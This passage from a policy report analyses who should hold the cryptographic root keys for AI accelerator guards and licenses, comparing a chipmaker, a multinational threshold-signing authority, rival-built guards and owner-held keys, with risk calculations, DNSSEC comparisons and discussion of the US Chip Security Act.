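Chips that customers already own are harder to restrict, since owners can decline the update. Petrie suggests that governments require the update or make it a condition of favorable treatment for future purchases, and that chipmakers might tie it to the warranty. Once owners have installed the update, rollback protection can keep them from reinstalling the old firmware. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and it rejects any older version.

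These estimates concern engineering, and Petrie made his without access to the chipmakers' internal designs. By December 2026, more than two years later, the US Congress was still debating whether to require much milder measures. The main delay may be getting a chipmaker to start, which would weaken the claim that the chipmaker is the quickest route. The chipmaker would still be quicker than any alternative that also needs new accelerator firmware, because that alternative would need both the chipmaker's cooperation and a new institution.

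### One company's powers

A chipmaker that held the root for both accelerators and guards would have these powers:

| Power | Ordinary use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a guard | Confirm that the guard is genuine | Certify a card that enforces no rules |
| Refuse to certify | Keep out flawed or counterfeit guards | Shut out a rival's guards or an unwelcome customer |
| Revoke a certificate | Withdraw a stolen key | Idle accelerators that a customer has already paid for |
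| Sign accelerator firmware | Repair security flaws | Remove the pairing check or change which guards count as valid |
| Raise the minimum firmware version | Retire firmware with known flaws | Prevent owners from going back to earlier rules |

The power to sign firmware matters most, because the firmware determines which issuers the accelerator accepts certificates from and whether it checks for revoked ones. A company with this power can take over the other powers even if they officially belong to someone else.

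Anyone who stole the firmware key would have the same power. Petrie also considers an employee of the chipmaker who adds a backdoor or creates a modified version. He suggests that several regulators sign each license, so that stealing one regulator's key is not enough to forge a license. He says only that the chipmaker must keep its firmware key secure.

### Why an independent guard does not remove the dependence

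A company other than the chipmaker could make the guard. For example, Amazon puts its own network controllers in Nvidia's NVL72 systems, according to Petrie and Aarne. But a keyed accelerator would have to reject such a card unless someone had approved it.

Suppose an independent company makes guard G and certifies it with its own root key. The firmware of accelerator A contains that company's public key, and A's pairing record identifies G. The chipmaker cannot forge a certificate for a false guard because it does not have the company's private key. But it can sign new firmware for A that contains a different public key and ignores the old pairing record. Once the owner installs this firmware, they can replace G with a card that enforces nothing, and A will accept it.

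Even if G is honest, it may be unable to prevent this. G could refuse to work with A if A ran unapproved firmware, but the two are no longer connected. An inspector could request an attestation from A and notice the unfamiliar firmware. But the certificates behind that attestation also come from the chipmaker, which could certify a false identity that reports the approved version.

The best argument for a single root at the chipmaker is probably that an independent issuer can increase the risk that the pairing is defeated. Suppose that in a given period there is a 2% chance that someone corrupts the chipmaker and, independently, a 2% chance that someone corrupts the guard company. If either company alone can defeat the pairing, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, compared with 2% for the chipmaker alone.

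If the accelerator requires both signatures, someone would have to corrupt both companies, and the chance of that is 0.02², or 0.04%. If the accelerator's read-only code extended Caliptra's two-signature rule to all of its firmware, with an outside party as the second signer, the chipmaker could no longer change the pairing check or any other firmware by itself. The chipmaker would have to agree to this before manufacturing the chip. Everyone would still have to trust it to have designed the read-only code honestly, and either signer could block an urgent repair.

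### Commercial interest

A chipmaker makes money by selling chips, so it has reasons to be lenient with customers and strict with rivals. Petrie thinks the chipmaker should probably not make licensing decisions, given such conflicts of interest. His example is the bad publicity from denying a license. He also expects chipmakers to want a mechanism that is cheap to develop and causes customers little disruption, so he recommends that outside auditors and researchers test it. With guards, the chipmaker could also refuse to certify a competitor's product and claim it was insecure, and few outsiders would know enough about the accelerator to dispute this.

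Supporters reply that governments can change the incentives. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce promise chipmakers better access to export markets if they install specified security features. In a second publication, CNAS (December 2024) proposed exempting hardware with such features from new export restrictions. A chipmaker could then earn more by building these features than by resisting them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a benefit for customers, who could use a chip's own location report to show that they had not passed the chip on to a prohibited buyer.

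But these rewards are for installing the mechanism, so a chipmaker could collect them and then certify guards carelessly. Petrie suggests that governments relax export controls if researchers find no significant bugs, but this would also reward a company for making bugs hard to find. It would address the conflict more directly to have a regulator decide which guards qualify while the chipmaker runs the servers, a division Petrie proposes for licenses. But the chipmaker would still sign the firmware, so the division would depend on its compliance unless the hardware also required the regulator's signature.

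The industry has shown little enthusiasm. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-security mechanisms before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to a former congressman who quotes it in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

### Orders from the home government

A chipmaker must obey the laws of the country where it is based. The American government could order Nvidia to stop certifying guards for a certain country or to revoke existing certificates. It could also demand a certificate for a guard that secretly copies data. Governments already restrict chip exports, but an export ban stops only future shipments, while control over the root could affect machines that are already running.

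Some supporters see this reach as the purpose of the mechanism. Petrie lists the ability to withhold new licenses in an emergency among its benefits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that shut down or limit themselves in an unauthorized area and periodically confirm to a "trusted authority" that nobody has tampered with them. It presents these features as a way to reduce smuggling and does not claim perfect security. A buyer in another country may reasonably see the same features as a threat.

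A government that can influence who runs a chipmaker might also be able to influence who uses its root. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Donald Trump had lobbied the board directly. The board had also opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Huang. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). None of these reports concerns Nvidia's keys, but a foreign agency would have an obvious reason to recruit someone with access to the root.

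One safeguard would limit what any key can do. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum version of the rules that would slow the accelerator somewhat but that nobody could revoke. A buyer would then know the worst that the key holder could legitimately do. But nobody could repair a security flaw in that version without the users' cooperation, and the mechanism would have little effect if the limits were too generous.

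### The H20 dispute and foreign buyers

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU it had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them.

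In a company blog post that August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that such controls would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that was designed to give the government access to its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He distinguished built-in controls from optional software that the user can turn off, such as a function for finding a lost phone.

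Reber's position is awkward for anyone who wants Nvidia to hold the root. An accelerator that stops when the company revokes its guard's certificate has something very like a kill switch, even if the mechanism is documented. CNAS answers that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. An openly documented pairing check would meet the objection to secrecy, but not Reber's objection to a single point of failure, which applies to any root key that one organization holds.

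Customers already run firmware that only Nvidia can sign, so if they trust the company not to sign an update that disables their accelerators, they might also trust it with pairing. But today an owner who becomes suspicious can usually refuse the next update and keep using the chip. The owner would not have that choice if the accelerator regularly needed new proof that its security processor's certificate was still valid. How much more trust pairing requires therefore depends on how often the accelerator needs such proof. If it checks its security processor only against a stored record, a foreign buyer has less to fear, but the issuer cannot quickly cut off a security processor whose key someone has stolen.

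Foreign buyers may also choose another supplier. The former congressman in Townhall recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and that foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He fears the same for AI chips. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Chinese buyers therefore have an alternative, and a root at Nvidia would have no control over Huawei's chips. But Huawei's sales grew while American export controls were in force, so the increase does not measure how many customers a pairing key would drive away.

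### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to be protected against smuggling but would leave largely open who holds the keys. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, would add a version of the bill to the annual defense bill. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The Secretary could accept, among other things, periodic on-site audits, statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips, or location checks in which a chip communicates with a trusted server.

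Of these three, only the location check would clearly need device keys, because the chip would have to sign its answers to stop another computer from replying in its place. Huizenga's text does not mention keys or specify who would run the server. It exempts companies that only fabricate chips for others, so the duty would fall mainly on designers such as Nvidia. They would most likely use the identity keys they already certify. The Commerce Department could record each chip's location and user and require companies to supply that information, but it would not gain the power to sign certificates or firmware.

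The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. A mechanism that keeps an accelerator idle without its guard would probably fall under this description. The clause does not forbid a chipmaker from building one, but the government could not easily use the Act to require it. Another clause rules out any requirement to change the hardware for location checks.

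The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve an earlier version of the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate's defense bill included the Act, although The Korea Times reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that it was still under consideration on 3 December. If Congress passed Huizenga's wording, chip designers would probably keep the keys by default, since the Act would create no other issuer.

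## The case for a governance authority under shared control

A chipmaker that holds the root key might satisfy its own government and most of its customers, but it would struggle to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs and enforce the limit with guards. If Nvidia held the root key, the American government could order it to certify guards that did not enforce the limit, and China could not prevent this. Rival companies would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the key holder could idle its competitors' accelerators or exempt its own.

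Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such agreements need verification because some governments may see a strategic advantage in breaking them. They expect the most serious attempts to come from well-resourced states. Their argument concerns detecting violations in general, but it is even stronger for keys, because a government that controls the only signing key can sign an exception instead of hiding a violation from the guards.

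The alternative is a governance key authority, a group of parties whose joint approval the devices require. Such an authority would also prevent any one member from imposing excessive restrictions on the rest, which is why Petrie and Aarne want several parties to approve each change of rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size, with offline licensing as one of its tools. The proposal's models include the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and the international bodies that monitor them. Those bodies inspect and report, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has no key that can shut down a member's reactor. An authority that could idle a member's accelerators would therefore have a power with little precedent in arms control.

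### Dividing the authority's powers

A governance authority under shared control might certify devices, approve pairings, sign rule updates, issue licenses and revoke any of these. The flexHEG designs describe updates and licenses but not the approval of pairings, so the division of powers has to be inferred.

Certification is the easiest task to delegate because it settles a factual question, whether a guard came from an inspected production line. The guard's maker could do it under supervision, and a separate office could then approve pairings between certified devices. If the accelerator checks both organizations' signatures, an attacker would have to corrupt both to install a false guard. Pairing approvals would also be frequent because hardware breaks, and seven governments can't meet every time a network card is replaced.

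Rule updates are rarer but far more dangerous, because whoever signs them can take over the other four powers, as a chipmaker can with its firmware key. Signing updates should probably require the highest threshold of the five.

Petrie and Aarne would have each license specify a minimum version of the rules. A guard would stop the accelerator if it had an older version or had gone too long without a license. The license issuer could therefore force owners to install an update that others had written. It could also idle every device by demanding a version that doesn't exist. To prevent this, a guard could ignore a new minimum unless the license also carried the update signers' signatures on that version.

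Separating revocation from licensing achieves less, because refusing a device's next license idles it just as surely as revoking its certificate. But revocation takes effect sooner. With three-month licenses and no revocation, someone with a stolen guard key could use it for up to three months. To allow a quick response, a small group might have the power to suspend a device for a week, or longer if the full authority confirmed the suspension.

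### How a guard counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give a short piece of pseudocode for threshold approval, the rule that at least k of n named parties must sign. Its inputs are the new firmware, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a table of authorized names and their public keys, and the number k. It works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of the firmware.
2. Start an empty set for the names of signers whose signatures pass.
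3. Take the next signature. If the name on it isn't in the table, skip it.
4. If the name is already in the set, skip it, so that nobody counts twice.
5. Look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it is valid, add the name to the set.
6. If the set now has k names, accept the firmware. Otherwise go back to step 3.
7. If the signatures run out first, reject the firmware.

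Suppose the threshold k is five and the authorized parties are A to G. An update arrives with valid signatures from A, B (twice), C, D and an outsider, X. The guard ignores B's second signature and X's signature, counts four authorized signers and rejects the update.

The code is a sketch, and a real guard would need more. It recognizes duplicates by name, so a party that registered the same public key under two names would have two votes. It doesn't compare version numbers, so on its own it would accept an old, flawed version that five parties had once signed. The table and k must also be in storage that the owner can't alter. Otherwise, the owner could set k to one, add a friendly party to the table, and need only that party's signature.

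Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a permitted range might take fewer signatures. They also allow an update to change the list of signers or the threshold itself. This makes it possible to replace a signer whose key has leaked, but it also lets any group large enough to pass such an update expel everyone else.

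### Separate signatures and shared keys

In this scheme each party has its own complete key. The alternative is a threshold signature, in which the parties hold shares of a single key. If any two of three holders can act, for example, the key can be the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. If five of seven holders are needed, the scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real schemes use the same method with a finite set of numbers.

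The holders can sign without bringing their key shares together. Each uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature that a device can check with one public key.

Members can also replace a holder without changing the devices, by issuing everyone new shares of the same key. All the old shares must then be destroyed, because any five people who kept theirs could still sign. The key is also vulnerable when it is created. If one machine generates it and then divides it, that machine has had the whole key, so the holders need to generate the shares jointly.

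Separate signatures avoid this because each party can generate its key on its own equipment. They also show who approved what, which treaty members would presumably want to know. A threshold signature typically looks the same whoever took part, and methods for sharing quantum-resistant keys are less mature. However, separate signatures take more space. Five of the quantum-resistant signatures that Caliptra uses would take about 23 kilobytes, which is trivial for a guard but a burden for a very small circuit, where a single public key is more practical. For guards, separate signatures seem the better choice.

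### Seven holders and five signatures

Suppose seven parties hold keys and a guard requires five signatures to accept an update. Any five parties can pass any update they like, and any three can block one, because only four others remain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number of votes needed to block as n − k, where n is the number of parties and k is the number of signatures required. That would be two here, but the other five could still pass the update, so blocking takes n − k + 1 votes.

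Now suppose that each party has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year and a 1% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent. The authority can no longer sign if at least three keys are lost:

P(loss) ≈ 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁵

There are 35 ways to choose three parties from seven, and the chance of losing four or more keys adds very little. A thief needs at least five keys, and there are 21 ways to choose five parties:

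P(theft) ≈ 21 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99² ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁹

With a single key, both chances would be 1 in 100. The same calculation for other thresholds shows how one risk trades against the other:

| Signatures required | Parties who can block | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 480 million |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 1 in 490 | 1 in 140 billion |
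| 7 of 7 | 1 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 100 trillion |

Requiring everyone's signature makes theft almost impossible, but the authority would have about a 7% chance each year of losing its ability to sign.

The very small probabilities assume that the parties' keys would be compromised independently, which is doubtful. All seven parties might buy the same model of HSM, and a flaw like ROCA in that model would expose every private key. A 1 in 10,000 chance of such a flaw would raise the chance of theft to about 1 in 10,000, some 48,000 times the figure in the table. The parties may also follow the same backup instructions or employ the same contractor. Using HSMs from different makers in different countries would make a shared flaw less likely.

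Deliberate refusals can be correlated. If three of the seven signers are military allies, they may withhold their signatures together in a crisis, and the guards can't distinguish this from three lost keys.

### When the key is lost or stolen

An accelerator also needs the authority's public key, and where the chip stores it determines who can change it. In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, the key was part of the firmware, so the chipmaker could replace it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) puts the key in the circuitry instead. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing.

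A block generates a random number, and the authorizer returns a license signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Someone who wanted to run the chip without licenses would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

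The blocks check licenses rather than guards, but an authority could license only accelerators with an approved pairing. The public key is hardwired, so new firmware can't replace it. This removes one of the chipmaker's most important powers, although the chipmaker still designs the circuit. Petrie would have auditors review the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

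He leaves open who should authorize use, but mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries as possibilities. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorizer's private keys, no chip could get another license, and the whole fleet would stop permanently. He therefore recommends encrypted backups in different parts of the world, HSMs and strict physical access controls. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so protecting against loss makes theft somewhat harder to prevent.

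Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie therefore recommends a quorum, which requires several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. Batch keys limit the damage only if the authority stores them separately. The batches might also have to be large, because changing a hardwired key means changing part of the pattern the factory uses to print the chips.

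A quorum of people couldn't approve each license, however. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. In practice, the holders would have to authorize a machine to sign for them, perhaps with a temporary key that they renew every few months. Someone who broke into the machine could issue licenses until the temporary key expired, and each block would need extra logic to check that the holders had approved that key.

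### A key that nobody can change

Petrie prefers hardwired public keys to keys written into antifuses after manufacture because the later step gives someone an opportunity to write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. But a hardwired key is permanent, so if someone stole the matching private key, every chip with that public key would accept the thief's licenses for as long as the chip worked. The authority could only ask owners to hand the chips over.

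A list of signers in updatable memory has the opposite weakness. The remaining members can sign an update that removes a stolen key, but five corrupt members out of seven can remove the two honest ones and lower the threshold to a single signature, and no later vote can reverse this. Requiring six signatures to change the list would make a takeover harder, but it would also make it harder to replace members who had lost their keys.

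One compromise would be to hardwire a second, reserve public key that can only retire the main key and approve its successor. People who don't hold the main key would keep the reserve key's private half offline and use it only in an emergency, such as to recover from the theft of the main key. But anyone who stole the reserve key could install their own successor to the main key, and the reserve key would be the hardest to replace.

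Hardwiring also makes the signing method permanent, and that method may not stay secure for as long as the chips are in use. Petrie would mix blocks that use different algorithms, some of them quantum-resistant, and ideally include a few that use no cryptography. An attacker who broke one algorithm would still face the other blocks. However, a legitimate user needs licenses for all of them, so each added kind of key is one more that could idle the chip if lost.

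### Vetoes, majorities and baseline rules

A treaty would also have to settle how many members can block a change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which every approver must sign each update. The approvers would be major states or blocs, whose public keys are installed in the guard during assembly. Smaller states could share a place. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, so owners couldn't keep running old rules.

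Requiring unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it. But a new restriction passes only if the approver least worried about AI agrees to it, and negotiations take longer with every approver added. A single approver could also refuse to sign anything until the current rules expired and all the accelerators locked down. To prevent this, the authority could let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

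Extensions also create a loophole. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly sign strict new rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If an extension takes two of three approvers instead, any two can threaten to withhold it unless the third meets their demands. Inspectors could check which version each chip runs, but the state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Another option is to keep each approver's private key inside a guard that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details of this still need research.

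The main alternative is a supermajority, with k of n votes needed to pass an update. States might then combine against one member, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that member uses. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block changes, which would be close to a veto again. Some governments might still accept majority rule as a check on concentrated power if they couldn't predict who would be in the minority.

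A baseline ruleset, like the irrevocable minimum version that Petrie and Aarne consider, would make being outvoted less harmful to a state. Devices would return to the baseline when their current rules expired, and it would always allow sufficiently small computations. The report compares it to a bill of rights. A state that disliked a new rule could let its devices fall back to the baseline instead of losing them. But major states would be unlikely to accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and the baseline would be very hard to build into early devices.

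The baseline would also do little for an owner whose pairing had been revoked. The guard enforces it, so an accelerator that rejects its guard would have no baseline to fall back to. Protecting such owners would require each accelerator to have some minimum capacity that worked without a guard, but an owner with enough accelerators might combine those capacities into a large total.

Another option is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. Voluntary updates have roughly this effect, because owners install only the ones that benefit them. Owners can also decline to repair a flaw that lets them break the rules.

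### The internet's root key

People from many countries already help look after the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, and this chain of authentication ends at a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, manages this key through a function called IANA.

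About four times a year, the root key signs the working keys for the following three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) reports that a month or two earlier Verisign, an American company, sends IANA a file with the public keys to be signed, and that staff from both organizations then meet with outside auditors and volunteers from the internet community.

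In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a volunteer explains that the root key is in HSMs that never connect to a network and can erase it if someone tampers with them. Volunteers who serve as cryptographic officers each bring a physical key that opens a safe-deposit box holding credentials needed for the key ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers, none of them affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, to activate an HSM.

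Each of the two sites has seven officers, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* also lists seven holders of recovery shares, including people from China, the United States and Trinidad and Tobago. IANA has separate plans for a lost key, a compromised key and officers who can't attend. The arrangement has been in place since 2010, and IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

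The DNS root also shows that an organization can replace a root key on which many machines depend. ICANN published a new key in January 2025. Many resolvers automatically trust a new key after seeing it signed by the old one for 30 days, and ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key before the changeover. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was still investigating reports of affected systems. The old key stays valid until January 2027, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, which gives three years as the ideal interval between changes.

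An authority for guards could copy DNSSEC's long overlap between old and new keys and its use of a rarely used key to approve working ones. But it would need to reach guards that are slow to adopt a new key. If 5% of guards missed a key change, 50,000 accelerators in a fleet of a million would be idle. The first change of the DNSSEC root key took place a year late, in October 2018. The delay gave organizers time to contact operators and software developers who hadn't adopted the new key, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) now also proposes moving from RSA to another signature algorithm. Resolvers can make that change with a software update, which would not work for a hardwired circuit.

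The DNS's three-of-seven threshold protects more against loss than theft, since it takes five absent officers to stop a ceremony but only three corrupt ones to activate an HSM. In the earlier example, the same threshold would make the chance of loss 1 in 480 million and the chance of theft 1 in 29,000, the reverse of the original figures. This makes sense for the DNS, where a missed signature could disrupt the internet, but members of an AI treaty might worry more about abuse.

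The officers also have little to disagree about. Verisign prepares the list of keys, and the officers witness the signing and publicly confirm that it followed the procedure. They don't vote on policy as representatives of their governments. The parties to an AI treaty, by contrast, would sign rules that might deprive some of them of a military or commercial advantage.

DNS resolver operators who stopped trusting ICANN could install a different root key or turn off signature checks. This limits what ICANN can do with its key, but a guarded accelerator must prevent its owner from doing the equivalent. Both sites that house the root key are in the United States, and other countries may tolerate this partly because they can stop relying on that key. They would have more reason to object if a US court order could stop their accelerators.

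Each HSM contains the whole root key and enforces the rule that three officers must be present, so someone who broke into the device or built a backdoor into it could use the key without any of them. A governance key authority could avoid this by having each party generate and keep its own signing key. But if all the parties bought the same HSM, they would still depend on one manufacturer, even if they came from different countries.

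## The case for trusting no single key holder

Shared control spreads the power to sign, but an authority's members may still depend on the same factory or on one list of genuine guards. The flexHEG papers suggest another approach, which is to arrange the tables of public keys and the guards themselves so that each party can check its rivals' work. A third approach, drawn from commercial security chips, is to let the owner hold the keys. None of these designs covers pairing, so one can only infer how they would affect it.

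### Several tables of public keys

If there is a single registry of devices and their public keys, everyone has to trust whoever keeps it. OpenTitan describes this as "no different" from trusting the chip's maker to issue certificates. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own table of devices and keys, so that a false entry would stand out unless every party had made the same one.

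If all the parties copy their table entries from one factory computer, whoever controls that computer can put the same false key in every table. Each party therefore needs its own test equipment to send the guard a random number, check the signature that comes back and record the public key.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping a representative of each major bloc in the factory at all times. It also suggests sending chips to randomly chosen testing facilities, so that an attacker could not steer a bad batch to a friendly facility. But a chip that went to only one facility might appear in only one party's table. For every table to be complete, every guard would have to go through every party's tester, which would add time and handling.

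A factory could keep copies of the guards' private keys, and even complete, accurate tables would not reveal this. The tables therefore work better if each chip generates its own secret.

The tables also would not reveal a hidden flaw in a guard's circuits. To find such flaws, *International Security Applications* recommends extensive tests, including detailed imaging of the chips, on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 altered guards, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten altered guards, it would be about 1%. Sampling is therefore a better defense against someone who wants to free a whole data center from its guards than against someone who needs only a few altered guards to steal a model.

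### When one table differs

Suppose American, Chinese and Indian testers each record every guard's public key at the factory. For guard 4417, the American and Indian tables list key P, but the Chinese table lists key Q. An owner connects a card that identifies itself as guard 4417 to accelerator A, which has never had a guard.

A sends the card a random number to sign. The signature proves which private key the card holds, but not which table is right. If it matches P, the Chinese entry may be a clerical error, or China may have changed it to cast doubt on a legitimate card. The United States and India may also have colluded to register a card that enforces nothing, in which case China has the only true entry. If the signature matches Q, China may have registered the false card, or the other two may have the wrong key.

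The accelerator can't resolve this, so its rule should depend on which mistake would do more harm. For a first pairing, A should refuse the card in both cases and report the conflict. A guard should cost far less than an accelerator, so the owner can install another guard that all three tables agree on while inspectors examine guard 4417 and the factory's test records.

An accelerator that is already working with its guard needs a more lenient rule. If one changed entry could stop it, any of the three governments could idle its rivals' data centers. The accelerator should keep its existing pairing record, mention the conflict in its attestation reports, and stop only if a second government also withdraws the entry.

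The parties would need a procedure for correcting honest errors. If each table had a wrong entry for one guard in a thousand, about 3,000 guards in a fleet of a million would have conflicting entries. The parties might also need a public log so that nobody could rewrite an entry unnoticed.

Accelerators would not need to store the tables. Three tables with a 32-byte fingerprint for each of a million guards would take 96 megabytes, a lot for a small security circuit. Each guard could instead carry a signed statement from each government confirming its key. This resembles threshold approval, except that each government vouches only for what its own tester observed, so the governments don't have to negotiate. Outsiders would still need the full tables to notice that a government had signed two different keys for the same guard.

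### Guards built by rivals

*International Security Applications* also describes a device in which everything passes through two guards. Each of two rival blocs designs and manufactures one guard to a common specification, and the device locks down if the guards' outputs don't match.

If the two blocs are East and West, an accelerator in East would have a guard from each and lock whenever the guards' outputs differ. If East's guard has a hidden command that lets a forbidden training run continue, West's guard still blocks the run, and the device locks. If West's guard hides copies of East's model weights in the outgoing data, East's guard doesn't produce the extra data, and the device locks again. Each bloc has to trust only its own guard, and other countries can trust the pair as long as they don't expect East and West to collude.

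The proposal doesn't address the engineering, which would be complicated. Two honest guards that choose their own random session keys will encrypt the same data differently, so the device would have to compare the data, or the guards' decisions, before encryption. The device could also miss a leak that doesn't change the data, such as small variations in when packets leave.

A flaw in the common specification would go unnoticed because both guards would have it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. Two guards that followed such a standard could agree with each other even though both had predictable keys. Joint review of the specification, with a justification for every choice, would make such a weakness harder to hide.

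An owner could also leave both guards alone and attack whatever compares them. The blocs would therefore still need either an enclosure that both trust or two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc. This is a serious weakness, because duplicating the guards helps with the chip's logic but leaves the blocs to agree on the physical defenses, which *International Security Applications* itself considers harder to verify. Nested enclosures avoid the need to agree, but if each can disable the accelerator when it detects tampering, either builder could disable it by arranging a false alarm.

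In the proposal's cost example, doubling the guards raises the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which would not make the idea unworkable. On $10 billion of accelerators, the difference is $500 million. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at about 5% if regulations require the system and 20% if it has high-level support. At 10%, doubled guards would probably need high-level support. Petrie and colleagues also allow one guard to manage several accelerators in a shared enclosure, which would reduce the cost but mean that one faulty guard could stop them all.

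The risk of stoppages grows with the number of guards that must agree. If each guard has a 1% chance of failing in a year, about 2% of accelerators with two guards would lock down, or 2,000 in a fleet of 100,000. Petrie and Aarne consider giving each accelerator three guards from different manufacturers and having it follow any two that agree. Only about 30 accelerators would then lock down, even if nobody replaced a failed guard during the year.

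Those figures cover only independent accidents. A bloc that planted a hidden command in its guards could make them all disagree at once and idle the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several guards may increase the risk of sabotage through a single compromised one. Voting among three guards would prevent one bloc from doing this alone, but a neutral party would have to build the third, and each bloc would worry that the builder might side with the other.

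For pairing, the accelerator's record would have to name each guard and the bloc that built it. Otherwise, East could replace West's guard with a second one of its own, and the outputs would match whatever the two guards allowed.

A cheaper option is for each bloc to build the protection for the other's chips, since it has a strong incentive to build something its rival can't defeat. *International Security Applications* considers this promising for enclosures. The builder might know of a hidden weakness but would need access to the chips to exploit it, which the owner could deny. This arrangement would probably not work for guards. If West built the only guard on East's accelerators, a deliberate flaw in the operating-license mechanism might let West restrict those accelerators in unexpected ways. West might not need to enter the data center, because licenses come from outside.

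### Keys held by the owner

A company that buys a guard may worry more about the guard's maker than about rival governments. OpenTitan's design gives the owner keys that the maker doesn't have. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the first chip with this design, made by Nuvoton, is already sold in Chromebooks. In March 2026 Google expected to deploy it in its own data centers later that year.

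At power-on, the chip's read-only code checks the maker's signature on an early layer of firmware. This layer then checks the owner's firmware against public keys the owner has stored. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the owner also has one key for unlocking the chip before a sale and another for approving the next owner. The maker can also approve a new owner but can't unlock a chip that still belongs to someone. A government that ordered the maker to take over a customer's chips would need the customer's unlock key or a way around the firmware that checks it.

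A newer OpenTitan draft suggests that owners keep their main key offline and require several people to take part in each use. Owners can also choose a setting that prevents anyone from using the unlock key to transfer the chip to a new owner, which limits the damage if someone steals that key.

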